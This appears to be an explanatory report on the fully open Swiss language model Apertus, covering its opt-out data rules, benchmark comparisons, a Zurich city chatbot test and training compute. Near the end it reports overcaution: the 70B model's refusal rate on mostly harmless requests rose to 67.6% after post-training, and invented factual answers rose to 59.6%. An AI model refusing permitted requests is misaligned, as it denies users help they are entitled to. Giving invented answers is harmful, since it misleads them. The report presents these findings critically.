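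BigScience built ROOTS, BLOOM's 1.6-terabyte corpus, before site owners began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in mid-2023. Volunteers, many of whom spoke the languages concerned, chose and documented the sources for about 62% of the text. The other 38% came from a filtered web crawl. BigScience published only part of the corpus, partly because the sources had different terms. Having volunteers choose sources gives people more say over what goes in, but it takes a lot of labour to produce a small corpus. BLOOM trained on about a fortieth as many tokens as Apertus 1.0.

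### What the rules cost

Fan and colleagues, who include the three leads of Apertus, tested one part of Leslie Teo's claim that open models perform worse because their developers do without some data. They trained two 1.5B models from scratch on 100B tokens each, one on the full web corpus and one on the same corpus without the sites that had opted out by January 2025.

Across ten general tests, the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8, and the model trained on everything averaged 42.5. The lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by about 0.3 points. Neither gap is big enough to mean much. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was still 42.6, probably because so many other sites repeat the news.

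Fan and colleagues did find losses in narrower areas. The model without opted-out sites was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead. The clearest loss was in medicine. The researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6T tokens without opted-out sites and trained it on another 100B, with or without medical sites that had refused crawlers. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter experiment, with 100B tokens in all, including them lowered the first score slightly and raised the second by only 0.6 points. The loss from excluding such sites may therefore grow with longer training, and the researchers leave open what happens in larger models.

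The Goldfish loss seems to reduce performance very little, if at all. In the Apertus team's own comparison, an 8B model trained with it did slightly better on most tests than one trained without it.

These results answer only part of Teo's point. Both of Fan and colleagues' models were trained on public web data, so the experiment doesn't measure what a company gains from books, paywalled journals or purchased data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues repeat the allegation that many open-weight models were trained on large amounts of illegal material. If that is true, Apertus gives up much more than the 8% of English text it filters out.

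### Objections to the rules

One objection is that a missing opt-out isn't consent. Many site owners have never heard of robots.txt. People who write on someone else's platform can't edit the file, and neither can the owner of a site that has gone offline. The Apertus team nevertheless discusses the filter under the heading "Consent". EU copyright law partly supports the team, since it lets developers mine publicly accessible works unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online works must be done in a machine-readable form. MINT-1T also shows how little data would remain if developers treated a missing opt-out as a refusal. Both points justify an opt-out system, but they don't show that owners who haven't opted out have consented.

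The Apertus team promises to respect later refusals, including for old crawls, but this can't remove a site's data from the weights of a model already trained on it. Version 1.5 was built by continuing to train the 1.0 models, which were trained on sites that hadn't refused by January 2025, so a newer filter only keeps a site out of the additional training data. The same limit applies to removal requests, unless the team retrains from an earlier point or from scratch.

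Another objection is that Apertus relied on help from less open models. For the first version, the team used Alibaba's Qwen models to rate the quality of computer code and grade translations into and out of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. It kept only the translations that scored at least seven. Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's training data, so nobody can fully trace why one example passed and another failed. For version 1.5, the team again used a language model as a judge, this time of possible answers for preference training, in which Apertus learns to favour the better of two responses.

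EuroLLM depends on Qwen more heavily than Apertus does. Its team had Qwen models rewrite mathematics questions and write new answers, then had another Qwen model grade the results. About 1.7 million synthetic examples went into the last phase of pretraining. In the Apertus grading, Qwen's scores affected which examples Apertus was trained on, but Qwen didn't write them. The Apertus team also publishes the Romansh examples and the scored answers from version 1.5, so others can grade them again with a different model.

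## How far the models trail, and why

The gap between fully open and open-weight models accounts for most of Apertus's distance from the frontier. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the closed ones, whereas Apertus and Olmo score well below open-weight models of their own size. Limited computing power explains part of the fully open models' lag, but training choices and post-training seem to matter at least as much.

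### Base models on the same tests

For their October 2026 report on Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on their own base models and other developers'. They chose the tests themselves, but before adding one they checked that they could reproduce scores others had published. The comparison leaves out BLOOM, as well as OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B, which came out later. All scores are percentages.

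| Base model | Global-MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Reasoning, maths and code (average) | Multilingual (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 59.3 | 43.8 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 49.1 | 48.0 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 54.9 | 36.8 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) | 78.6 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 53.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 56.0 | 38.5 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 44.3 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 40.5 |
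| Qwen3.5 9B (open-weight) | 77.1 | 58.4 | 71.9 | 48.3 |

Global-MMLU contains exam questions, from school to professional level, in dozens of languages. Each question has four answers to choose from, so guessing gives about 25%. MMLU-Pro has harder questions in English with up to ten answers, so guessing gives little more than 10%. The third column averages eight tests, including logic puzzles, planning problems, school and competition mathematics, and short Python programs that must pass automatic checks. The last column averages six tests of language understanding and everyday reasoning in several languages.

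The scores reflect the projects' priorities. Apertus 70B leads Olmo 3 32B by ten points on Global-MMLU but trails it by four on MMLU-Pro and by nine on reasoning, mathematics and code. EuroLLM-22B comes within five points of Apertus on Global-MMLU with less than a third of the parameters, but scores lowest of the larger models on the two columns that mostly use English.

Qwen3.5 27B beats all the fully open models in every column. It leads Apertus 70B by 19 points on Global-MMLU, although languages are Apertus's strongest area. Even Qwen3.5 9B beats Apertus 70B in three of the four columns. The fully open models are close only in the last column, where Apertus 8B is slightly ahead of Qwen3.5 9B.

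Since the first version of Apertus, the 8B model's average on reasoning, mathematics and code has risen from 34.0 to 53.1, and the 70B model's from 42.6 to 58.3. The multilingual averages have fallen by less than a point.

### After post-training

Post-training changes the order somewhat. Apertus 1.5 8B is the best of its size at following instructions. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer follows instructions such as a word limit, it scores 87.1, compared with 84.3 for Qwen3.5 9B and 82.8 for Olmo 3 7B. It also leads on a multi-turn, multilingual version of the test.

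Apertus remains weak in mathematics and programming. With reasoning switched off, Apertus 70B scores 52.9 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 65.3 for Olmo 3.1 32B and 74.9 for Qwen3.5 27B. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the three score 70.3, 86.9 and 96.2. Qwen also leads Apertus on a test of knowledge about Switzerland, 74.3 to 69.8.

Apertus trails Olmo most when both reason in writing before they answer. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school pupils, Apertus 70B scores 21.7 and Olmo 3.1 32B scores 78.8. Olmo 3 7B, a tenth the size of Apertus 70B, scores 69.1. Olmo is also fully open, so openness can't explain the gap.

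For translation, Xu and colleagues asked bilingual people to rate unlabelled translations from 0 to 100. EuroLLM-22B beat Apertus 8B on six of the eight language pairs outside Romansh and Swiss German. From German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Apertus scored 77.1 and EuroLLM 3.5. Both models did poorly in Swiss German. The raters came from the team and its professional network, and the EuroLLM model was nearly three times as big, but the gap in Sursilvan is so large that these limitations hardly affect that result.

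Apertus's long context window is less useful than its size suggests. On RULER, a set of tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text, Apertus 70B scores 91.7 with 8,000 tokens of text but 45.6 with 256,000, where Qwen3.5 27B scores 94.8. Apertus also can't call outside software while reasoning, a serious limit for agents that must plan and act over many steps. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, the Ticino firm that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that its agentic abilities have improved considerably but still trail those of other open-weight models.

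Some of the improvement from post-training may be specific to the tests the team used as a guide. Between the first stage of post-training and the finished model, the 70B model's average rose by nine points on those tests, but by about three on six tests the team had set aside.

### Liip's tests in Zurich

Liip (2026), which is outside the Apertus project, runs two versions of the city chatbot ZüriCityGPT, one on Apertus and one on an OpenAI model. Both search the city's official website for relevant passages and pass them to the language model, which writes an answer. Liip's software grades each answer from 1 to 6 and counts anything above 3 as good.

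| Model in the chatbot | Answers graded | Good answers | Faithfulness to sources (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 1,466 | 40.2% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 287 | 59.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,935 | 70.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 216 | 86.6% | 0.84 |

Apertus gained 19 points between versions, but the OpenAI score it is compared with rose 16, so the gap only shrank from 30 points to 27. Luna is the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, so the gap to OpenAI's best model is presumably wider.

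Liip is more positive, concluding that answer quality is now equivalent on most questions. It bases this mainly on two tests that gave both chatbots the same questions. On 20 questions asked by one person, Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15, with ties on 12 questions. On 25 questions from real users, Apertus averaged 4.92 and Luna 5.08. Using the same questions makes the comparison fairer, but 45 questions is a small sample, and on the 25 from real users Luna still gave good answers 92% of the time, compared with 76% for Apertus.

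Part of the difference comes from the search software. Apertus 1.5 got full marks when asked in German how old Zurich is, but only a 2 when asked in English, probably because the open-source search model had trouble matching an English question with German pages. Liip also gives the Apertus version only half as much source text, because Apertus costs about four times as much per token as Luna. A city that wants to avoid OpenAI therefore has to pay more for somewhat worse answers.

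Apertus 1.5 also refuses more often than 1.0. When asked who the mayor was, 1.0 named the previous mayor, while 1.5 replied that its sources didn't contain the name. A refusal is better than a wrong answer here, but Xu and colleagues found that the model refuses too often. On a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the 70B model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6% during post-training. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the rise is more informative than the final figure. Refusing more hasn't made the model more accurate on short factual questions, where its share of invented answers rose from 54.0% in version 1.0 to 59.6% in 1.5.

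### The lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that the best closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. After Kimi K3 was released, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimated the gap at three to five months, down from an earlier range of six to nine.

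These averages probably make open-weight models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The gap also varies by skill. Barry found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

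Apertus trails by much more. Federico Magnolfi, who leads language processing at Artificialy, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models when it launched in September 2025. "Two years is enormous in a sector that advances every three months," he said. Artificialy earns money from Apertus, so he has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

The Apertus team's results allow a rough estimate of how far fully open models lag behind open-weight ones, though no one seems to have published a separate figure for this. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, more than 19 months before Apertus 1.5, yet it beats Apertus 1.5 70B on 17 of the 19 tests in the main comparison of post-trained models. Apertus 1.5 8B wins 14 of the 19 against Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released almost exactly two years earlier. So in July 2026, the 70B model was at least 19 months behind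 an open-weight model of the same size, and the 8B model was probably a little under two years behind.

One can't simply add this lag to the three or four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones, because the leading open-weight models are far bigger than Apertus, and a canton or hospital may not have the machines to run them. For such users, Qwen3.5 27B is a more realistic alternative to Apertus than Kimi is.

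### What computing power explains

The standard estimate of the computation needed for pretraining is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the program does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Apertus 1.0 70B, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

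| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176B | 0.37T | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22B | 4T | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Prelude 9B | 9B | 10T | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8B | 19T | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32B | 6T | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70B | 17T | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes or token counts of their leading models, so the same calculation isn't possible for them. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, a dated comparison, has 405B parameters and was trained on about 15.6T tokens. That took about 38 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024, roughly six times as many as Apertus 1.0 70B. Today's frontier models have presumably taken far more.

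The rule also covers only the final run. Xu and colleagues put the main training runs for version 1.5 at about 2 million of the 9 million GPU hours allocated to the whole project. Much of the rest went on experiments, post-training and testing.

Computing power doesn't explain the ranking, although more of it would surely help Apertus. Olmo 3 32B beats Apertus 70B on MMLU-Pro, mathematics and code with about a sixth of the computation. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15T tokens, so that model took about as much computation as Apertus 1.0 70B and slightly less than version 1.5, yet it is better at almost everything.

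One likely cause is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Xu and colleagues now think they set it too low for the first 70B model, and results improved when they doubled it for version 1.5. The small gap between the first Apertus 8B and 70B models fits this explanation. On MMLU, the English test from which Global-MMLU derives, the 70B scored only 2.5 points higher than the 8B, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. Olmo 3 gained 12 points from 7B to 32B.

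The choice of data also matters. Version 1.5 of the 8B model was trained with only about a quarter more computation than version 1.0, but its average score on reasoning, mathematics and code rose by 19 points. In the last main stage of pretraining, the team raised the share of mathematics and code from 15% of the text to 41%. It also added a small amount of text formatted as instructions and answers, which improved the same skills. A large part of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English, which helps on Global-MMLU but leaves less room for the material that Olmo concentrates on. The opt-out rules probably explain little of the gap, since Fan and colleagues found only a small loss on general tests.

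Post-training may be the biggest remaining difference. Before post-training, K2-V2, a fully open 70B model from a university in Abu Dhabi, scores 45.4 on MMLU-Pro, about the same as Apertus 1.5 70B. After post-training, K2-V2 scores 73.3 and Apertus 56.4. K2-V2 follows instructions far worse than Apertus, scoring only 31.1 on IFEval, but its MMLU-Pro result suggests that Apertus could improve considerably without more pretraining or less openness. Ai2's extra weeks of post-training on Olmo 3.1 also support this.

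Experience also matters. Xu and colleagues had to discard their first attempt at the opening stage of the 8B run. The learning rate was too high, and the launch program had missed the best English web text, the mathematics and the code because people had stored the data in personal folders without a central list. Later, an automatic clean-up on the supercomputer deleted part of the prepared corpus, which the team had to regenerate. The team deserves credit for publishing these mistakes, which other public projects can now avoid.

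### Whether the work continues

A team can apply what it learns from such mistakes only if it trains another model. The Apertus team trained the 70B version of 1.5 on half the tokens it had planned, to free computer time for the next pretraining project. Training on all of them would have roughly doubled the 1.5 million GPU hours that the main stages took. For about two weeks, the team also had to train at night and on weekends because another project needed all of Alps.

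The cut hurt the 70B model's new abilities most. It was trained on about half as much image data as the 8B model and is hardly better at understanding pictures. It scores lower on questions about charts (72.8 against 78.7), though its scores on text held up. Given the low learning rate in the original run, starting again may well be a better use of the machine than continuing to repair the old model.

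Ai2's problem is the loss of staff. Ali Farhadi left as chief executive in March 2026, and at least ten people from the institute, including the core of the Olmo team, have joined Microsoft. Ai2's main funder has reportedly shifted towards applied work, though it has not confirmed this, and the shift could make it harder to replace the people who left.

Ai2 has since released mostly small models and has not publicly confirmed that it is training a larger successor to the 32B Olmo 3. But its new GPU cluster and its code for training large mixture-of-experts models suggest that it is considering one.

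The lag grows by a month every month. When the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 launched, they nearly matched Qwen3. By December 2026, Qwen3 was 20 months old, and Alibaba had since released Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6.
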